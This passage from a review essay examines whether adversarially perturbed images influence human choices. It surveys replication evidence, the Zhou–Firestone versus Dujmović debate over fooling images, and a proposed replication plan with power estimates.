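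The result shows that each network can be confidently wrong about pictures on which people agree, and that none of the four is clearly closer to people. On ordinary photographs, good networks and people mostly give the same answers, even if they rely on different features. Searching for disagreements reveals such differences quickly, but it finds rare cases as readily as common ones, so the result does not show how often the networks would disagree with people on other pictures.

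Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree with one another.

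These findings are compatible with the strong effects on people. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable under small changes to its training photographs, but it does not directly constrain its answers to pictures far from them, which the search could reach. A robust network can therefore share enough features with people for its perturbations to change their answers near a photograph, yet still classify more distant pictures differently than people do. The claim that robust networks see as people do should therefore be limited to pictures close to photographs.

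The two studies also used different networks. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value (ε = 4). Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with a limit on the total change, and found that those trained with a per-value limit steered people less well. The ResNet-50 from 2023 might have matched people better on the new pictures, but the search targeted four other networks.

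More robust networks did not clearly agree more with people. Across the 17 networks, the correlations between a network's agreement with people and its size, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation must reach about 0.48 in either direction to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so a moderate link could have been missed.

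## Has an independent group replicated the effect?

Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the 2018 laboratory experiment or the 2023 online experiments. As of December 2026, single short searches of the web, PubMed and a preprint server found no direct replication. These searches could have missed a paper with an unexpected title, and a group that failed to replicate the effect may not have published its results. So far, the evidence that subtle perturbations affect people comes from one team, and outsiders have tested only related claims.

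### One laboratory data set in two papers

The 2018 paper and Experiment 1 of the 2023 article report the same answers from the same 38 people, as Veerabadran and colleagues say in their data statement, so they are one successful experiment. Counting them as two in a meta-analysis would make the confidence interval about 30% too narrow.

Experiments 2 to 4 of the 2023 article are conceptual replications of the laboratory result, because they used other participants, photographs from two other collections, a different set of networks and a different task. But all seven people who wrote the 2018 paper are among the 2023 article's eleven authors. A team that reuses its methods can also repeat its mistakes, and it may have learned which classes and pictures work without writing this down. A simple software error is an unlikely explanation for Experiment 4, because it would have to make people's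 choices change with the question.

The team's untimed cat and dog task and its two-network version of Experiment 4 were also close to repeats of two of its own experiments. Both results went in the same direction as the originals, but the shifts in the two-network version were less than half the original size.

Other researchers often cite the laboratory result without testing it. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), for example, puts the loss of accuracy at about 10%, above the published interval of 4 to 9 points.

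Some outside evidence is indirect. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a 2019 brain-imaging study in which Han and co-workers found that early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. If people's brains treated the two alike, they could not respond to the perturbations at all. But random noise also has a different texture from a perturbation, so a flipped perturbation would have been a better comparison. Yuan and colleagues found that altered faces changed people's answers in the intended direction, but those alterations were not subtle.

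### The nearest outside test

The closest thing to an independent test is the standard-network condition in a study by Gaziv and colleagues, none of whom were on the original team. The perturbations in that condition barely affected people's answers, although they were about as large as the largest ones in the 2023 online experiments.

The result looks like a failed replication, but three differences in method should each weaken the effect. The perturbations came from one network, participants had nine possible answers, and they named a single picture instead of choosing between two versions of it.

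Perturbations from one network usually transfer less well, and Gaziv and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested a second network with the same design and training but a different random start. The effects matched those on the first network less closely for standard networks than for robust ones. A perturbation that has less effect on such a similar network is unlikely to influence people.

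Naming a picture from nine options is also a less sensitive task than a paired choice. Under the signal detection model, an influence that shifts paired choices by 2 points would have roughly these effects on the nine-answer task:

| Measure | Without the influence | With the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choice, target version chosen | 50% | 52% |
| Nine answers, original category missed | 11.6% | 13.1% |
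| Nine answers, target class named | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Detecting a rise from 1.5% to 1.8% with 80% power takes nearly 30,000 answers in each condition. If each of the 119 participants completed one session, the study collected about 12,000 answers in total, split among several networks and perturbation sizes. It would almost certainly have missed an effect of this size.

The result does limit how large the effect could be. If the standard-network condition was about as precise as the clean and noisy ones, the study would have detected a 15-point rise in naming errors but could have missed a rise of 4 or 5 points. Perturbations from a single standard network therefore cause far fewer naming errors in people who see a photograph briefly than in networks. The 2018 title might lead a reader to expect that people are fooled often, and the result is evidence against that, but it is not evidence against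 a 2-point bias in a paired choice.

Other independent studies are further from a replication. The human test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that common attacks fool people, but it used three judges from the research team and had no flipped control. Reznik and colleagues had people choose between two answers, as the 2018 experiment did, but used generated pictures instead of perturbed photographs.

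### Can people guess what a network will answer?

Outside researchers have put a related claim to a much harder test. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and two co-authors published fooling images that a network confidently labelled as a bagel, a pinwheel and other objects. They called some of the images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing whether people could recognize them, which Zhou and Firestone later did.

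Participants were told that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and were asked to guess those answers. In Experiment 1, they saw a fooling image with two labels, the network's label for it and a random one from another image. A random label might be easy to reject on color alone, since a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Experiment 2 therefore paired the network's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel". Experiments 3a and 3b offered all 48 labels at once, and in 3b participants said what the picture showed instead of guessing the machine's answer.

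The later experiments used other kinds of image. In Experiment 4, people matched labels to patterns resembling television static. Experiment 5 used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, and participants chose among the nine digits other than the original. Experiment 6 used photographs with a small perturbed patch in one corner, and Experiment 7 used computer-generated 3D objects with altered surfaces.

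Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the same public data.

| Experiment | Choice | People analysed | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
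| 3a | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Eight static patterns | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Nine digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Two labels, altered corner | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | Two labels, 3D objects | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ this much without any error. Suppose that every participant in Experiment 3 matched the network on 10% of trials and gave some other answer on the remaining 90%. With 48 trials, the average person would have 4.8 matches, while someone guessing would average one. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, and half of those with exactly one. The expected count is then

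1 − 0.9⁴⁸ − ½ × 48 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁷ ≈ 98%.

At an agreement rate of only 10%, 98% of people would still agree with the network above chance, and at 5%, 81% would. In the real data, Dujmović and colleagues found that none of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the network on half of the images.

The agreement was also uneven across images. In Experiment 3b, only one pattern, which looks like a chain-link fence, led most people to choose the network's label. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. In Experiment 3a, the network's label ranked ninth in popularity on average, and Zhou and Firestone found it among people's top five for 63% of the images. If its average rank for those images was 2.5, it must have averaged about 20th for the other 37%, not much better than the 24.5 expected from random ranking.

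Strict counts of how many individuals beat chance can mislead in the opposite direction. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* reports that only 8.4% of participants were significantly above chance in Experiment 4, compared with 81% by the original count. But each person had only eight trials, and the code for this experiment uses 99% confidence intervals, so a participant needed at least five matches to qualify. If everyone had a 29% chance of agreeing with the network on each trial, only about 5% of participants would get that many, compared with fewer than 1% if everyone were guessing. The low count therefore reflects the small number of trials more than people's ability to do the task.

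The blog post also suggests that people in Experiment 4 did better on later trials because they could rule out patterns they had already chosen. That may be part of the explanation, but the post's fitted line starts at about 25% on the first trial, twice the chance rate, when people had no earlier choices to rule out.

Its criticism of the digit experiment is more serious. Participants answered "8" so often that the author doubted they were responding to the perturbations at all. If every digit was the target equally often, a fixed preference for "8" could not raise average agreement above 11%, so it does not fully explain the observed 16%. But 16% is still weak agreement, and this was one of the experiments that altered an existing image instead of inventing a pattern.

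### Five experiments with other images and labels

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers presented an early version of their criticism at a conference in 2019. Their full paper in 2020 added five experiments, each with 200 participants recruited online. The experiments varied the incorrect labels, the images and the way the images were made.

| Experiment | Images and answers | Average agreement | Chance |
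|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten of the 2019 images, random wrong labels | 49.8% | 25% |
| 1 | The same images, wrong labels that fit the pattern | 28.5% | 25% |
| 2 | Images that others judged most like the category | Well above chance | 25% |
| 2 | Images that others judged least like it | Below chance | 25% |
| 3 | Images made to fool an ImageNet network | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | Images made to fool a digit network | Near chance | 10% |
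| 4 | New static patterns, pick one of three | At chance | 33.3% |
| 5 | Images on which networks agree, random wrong labels | Above chance | 25% |
| 5 | Images on which networks agree, wrong labels that fit | Slightly below chance | 25% |

Experiment 1 shows most clearly how the wrong labels matter. One image contains a bright orange curve, and the network classifies it as a volcano. A participant choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can pick "volcano" because of the curve. If the other labels are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the curve no longer helps much. The network, however, was more than 99% confident in "volcano" even with all 1,000 categories available.

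In Experiment 2, the researchers used different images for the same categories. Nguyen's team had made five images for each category, and 100 people chose the ones that looked most and least like it. The network was equally confident about both, but people were not. If people classified these images the way the network does, they should have recognized another penguin image made by the same method about as well.

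To address the objection that images made for one network may not fool other networks either, Experiment 5 used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People still did not prefer the networks' label when the other labels also fitted the pattern.

### Firestone's defence

The journal *eLife* published the reviews of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues and named Chaz Firestone as a reviewer. One reviewer, evidently Firestone, writes as an author of the 2019 study and defends it at length.

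The main argument is that the two teams asked different questions. A diet can be judged by the average weight lost or by how many dieters lost any. If 95% of dieters lose a little weight, the diet may not be good, but it isn't totally ineffective. Similarly, the 2019 study set out to refute the description "totally unrecognizable", and counting the people who scored above chance does that. The reviewer adds that Nguyen had since agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Average agreement, the critics' own measure, was also above chance in all eight experiments, so the conclusion holds by that measure too.

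The reviewer also objects to how the critics chose their material. People who look for wrong labels that fit a pattern will find labels that appeal to others too, because they share the same visual system. The 2019 study used the images as their makers published them and predicted that people would fail to decipher some of them, so picking out the worst ones confirms that prediction. In Experiment 3, participants may have avoided the label "lesser panda" because they did not know that it means a red panda.

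In the first version of the paper, the researchers judged for themselves which images looked most and least like their category. In response to the objection about this choice, they ran a better version of Experiment 2 with images chosen by the separate group of 100 people, and agreement still fell from above chance to below it. They also withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" and accepted that their results are compatible with the modest claim that people can make some sense of these images.

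The critics did not accept that the 2019 study had made only that modest claim. Its text also refers to "surprisingly universal agreement" and to core visual features that the images share with the objects. The critics have the better case on this point. An orange curve in an image is enough for people to choose "volcano" over a random label, but that choice is weak evidence that people and networks recognise volcanoes in the same way. The older claim that nobody could make anything of the images was also wrong.

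The reviewer found Experiment 4 the most convincing. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and changed them step by step until one network was over 99% confident of its label. People could not tell which pattern belonged to which category, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single pattern. The reviewer suggested that human eyes may be too coarse to pick up the relevant detail. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason people and networks disagree in general, because many attacks rely on changes that people see perfectly well, such as a new color or an unusual pose.

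### Why this dispute does not settle the question

Neither side of this dispute tested whether a small perturbation of a photograph shifts people's choices. A fooling image has no correct answer, its pattern is easy to see, and participants look for what it resembles. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, both versions of the photograph showed the same omelette, and most people felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People could be good at finding a bagel in a golden blob but unaffected by a change of two pixel levels, or bad at finding the bagel but affected by the change.

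Zhou and Firestone did not expect their result to extend to subtle perturbations. They mention a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a tiny change to every pixel, and doubt that people could see the gibbon even if they had to choose between two answers. Neither their success nor the later criticism of it is therefore evidence for or against a 2-point shift. Dujmović and colleagues accept the 2018 effect as statistically significant but small, and suggest that people may be using superficial features there as well.

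Their Experiment 4 used the closest method, also changing pixels step by step to raise a network's confidence. Its result is consistent with the null result from the standard network in the nine-answer task, since both studies made each image with one standard network. Together, the two results make it unlikely that perturbations made this way usually contain anything people can readily recognise. No independent group has tested perturbations computed on several networks at once.

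The two kinds of task may overlap at larger perturbation sizes. Participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments knew about the comparison with a machine, so those who saw a difference may have tried to guess the machine's answer, much as participants did in 2019.

### What a decisive replication would look like

An independent team would need to repeat the original experiment closely, then test whether the result holds for new pictures and new classes. It should also repeat the naming task, whose laboratory version had 38 participants. The plan below includes all three steps.

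| Part | Pictures | People | Published effect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of Experiment 4 | The original pairs at all four sizes | 400 online, 96 trials each | 5 to 7 points | Whole 95% interval below 3 points |
| Paired choice at ε = 2 | 600 new photographs, 12 pairs of classes | 600 online, 192 trials each | About 2 points | Whole 95% interval below 2 points |
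| Brief naming at ε = 32 | 200 original and 200 new photographs | 200 in a laboratory, 200 trials each | 4 to 9 points more errors | Whole 95% interval below 4 points |

If people vary as much as they did in 2023, the 95% interval in the repeat of Experiment 4 would extend about 1 point either side of the measured shift, which is narrow enough to distinguish a true shift of 6 points from zero. The repeat should keep the original mixture of perturbation sizes, because people who have seen a large perturbation may learn what to look for in a small one.

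The part with new pictures should use ε = 2 throughout, so that participants get no such lesson. Half of the trials would show photographs perturbed towards two different classes, and the question would alternate between those classes as before. The other half would show the same photographs with the two perturbations mirrored left to right. If "cat" perturbations work because they contain a coarse fur-like texture, people should still pick the picture with the mirrored "cat" perturbation when asked which is more cat-like. If the perturbation has to fit the photograph, as it does for networks, this preference should largely disappear.

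With 600 people and 600 photographs, the interval for the unmirrored pairs would extend about 1 point either side of the estimate. This assumes that underlying rates vary by 5 points between people and that the size of the shift varies by 10 points between photographs. The study would then have about 98% power to detect a 2-point shift. If there were no shift, it would have about a 98% chance of ruling out a 2-point shift.

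Unlike the original four, the 12 pairs should include some made up of two animals, such as cat and dog, and some made up of two objects, such as truck and chair. The shift at ε = 2 may vary between pairs of classes by about 1.5 points, which is the earlier spread scaled down to this size. If it does, the study would still have about 80% power in a test that treats the classes as a sample.

In the naming part, each person would see 200 different photographs, 100 adversarial and 100 flipped, and different people would see the two versions of each photograph. The 95% interval should then extend about 2 points either side of the measured rise in errors. The test would also include pictures of airplanes and other unrelated objects, perturbed towards "cat" or "dog" and compared with flipped copies, to provide the baseline that the 2018 experiment lacked.

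A null result would mean little if the perturbations were faulty, so the team should first test them on a held-out network, which should choose the target version on roughly 85% of pairs at ε = 2. It should also include a few pictures from a robust network, which are known to change people's answers strongly. If even those had no effect, the problem would more likely be the display or the participants' attention.

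The replication could keep the number of judgments per picture equal, as Reznik and colleagues did, by giving each new participant the pictures that the fewest people had seen. It could also tell only half of its participants about the comparison with a machine, to test whether mentioning it encourages deliberate guessing. A plan registered in advance would fix the classes, the exclusions and the main tests.

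The hardest part of a replication may be getting the original pictures. If outsiders cannot get them, they could recompute the perturbations for Experiments 2 to 4, since Veerabadran and colleagues list the source photographs and describe the algorithm in detail. The recomputed perturbations would differ slightly because the procedure rotates and shifts the photograph at random. Experiment 5 would be harder to rebuild because its networks were trained on an in-house Google data set.

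Paying participants would be comparatively cheap, at roughly $1,800 to $3,400 for the two online parts before platform fees. This estimate assumes the 2023 rate of $8 to $15 an hour and five seconds per trial.

If the repeat of Experiment 4 failed while the held-out network and the robust pictures behaved as expected, the published effect would be in serious doubt. If the repeat succeeded but the new pictures showed nothing, the effect might depend on the original photographs and classes, or on having seen larger perturbations first. If mirrored perturbations worked as well as unmirrored ones, people would be responding to something in the perturbation that barely affects networks. A true shift of about 1 point on the new pictures would probably leave the question open, because an interval from 0 to 2 points would be compatible with both no effect and most of the published effect.
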